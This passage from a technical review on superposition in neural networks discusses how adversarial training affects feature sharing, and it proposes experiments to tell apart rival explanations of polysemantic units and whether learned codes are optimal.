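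Bereska and colleagues call these two outcomes abundance and scarcity. When a network has spare capacity, it may add features that help it resist attacks, and when capacity is tight, it may have to drop some. The trends with task difficulty and width support this idea, but some results don't fit. For example, moderate adversarial training sometimes raised F while stronger training lowered it. F also doesn't measure interference, so an increase in F doesn't show that a robust network's features overlap more.

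A code that is vulnerable to attack could still be optimal for the training objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on ordinary inputs, so it gives no weight to inputs that an attacker would choose. The same code could be a bad choice for a system that has to resist attacks.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

The rival explanations predict different effects from changing the width or the random initialisation. The predictions in the table are inferences from the mechanisms described above, not published results, and they assume independent features.

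| Explanation | Width raised above the number of features | New random initialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing saves width | Sharing no longer lowers the loss | Equally important and common features get similar shares of a dimension |
| Accidental sharing | Shared units become rarer, roughly as 1/m | Different features share units |
| Rotated orthogonal features | Units stay polysemantic, but directions stay orthogonal | Units mix features differently, still without overlap |

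One can test whether the autoencoder mixed two features by retraining it with a different penalty or dictionary size, leaving the network unchanged. If the features then separate, the autoencoder probably caused the mixture. One could measure how often autoencoders mix features by using artificial activations whose true features are known, like those of Korznikov and colleagues.

Changing how often features occur would test the scaling theory. At α = 1.2, Liu and colleagues predict that the loss falls as 1/m with strong superposition but only as 1/m^0.2 with weak superposition. At α = 2, it should fall as 1/m^2 with strong superposition and 1/m with weak. Training language models of different widths but the same depth on text with altered word frequencies would test these predictions. It still wouldn't show whether the code is optimal, because the exponent doesn't measure how far the loss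 is above its minimum.

Varying sparsity during training can test whether a network gets stuck in a suboptimal arrangement. In small models, one can calculate the activation probability below which two features should share a dimension. If training finds the best arrangement, the network should stop sharing near this threshold as the features become more common, and start again near it as they become rarer. If the two changes happen at clearly different probabilities, the arrangement depends on the network's history as well as on what is optimal.

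A direct test of optimality needs a random code and the best known code for the same features, loss and type of decoder. A useful score is

(random loss − learned loss) / (random loss − best known loss)

which is 0 for a code no better than random and 1 for one as good as the best known. In the network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained to compute 100 functions with 50 units, the trained codewords score about 0.99 when compared with the random and designed ones. This suggests that training can find a nearly optimal choice of shared units, although a better design might exist and the network is very small.

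The same comparison would test whether networks learn the folded codes of Bauer and Bialek. One could train a network to send a single signal through two noisy units with a fixed output range. The network would need a nonlinear decoder and enough precise layers before the noise to produce several branches. In the earlier calculations for squared error, the best number of branches in the second unit falls as the noise rises. If the trained networks also used fewer branches at higher noise, limited precision would be a good explanation for the ambiguity. If both units stayed linear even at the lowest noise level, training would have missed a better code that the network could represent.
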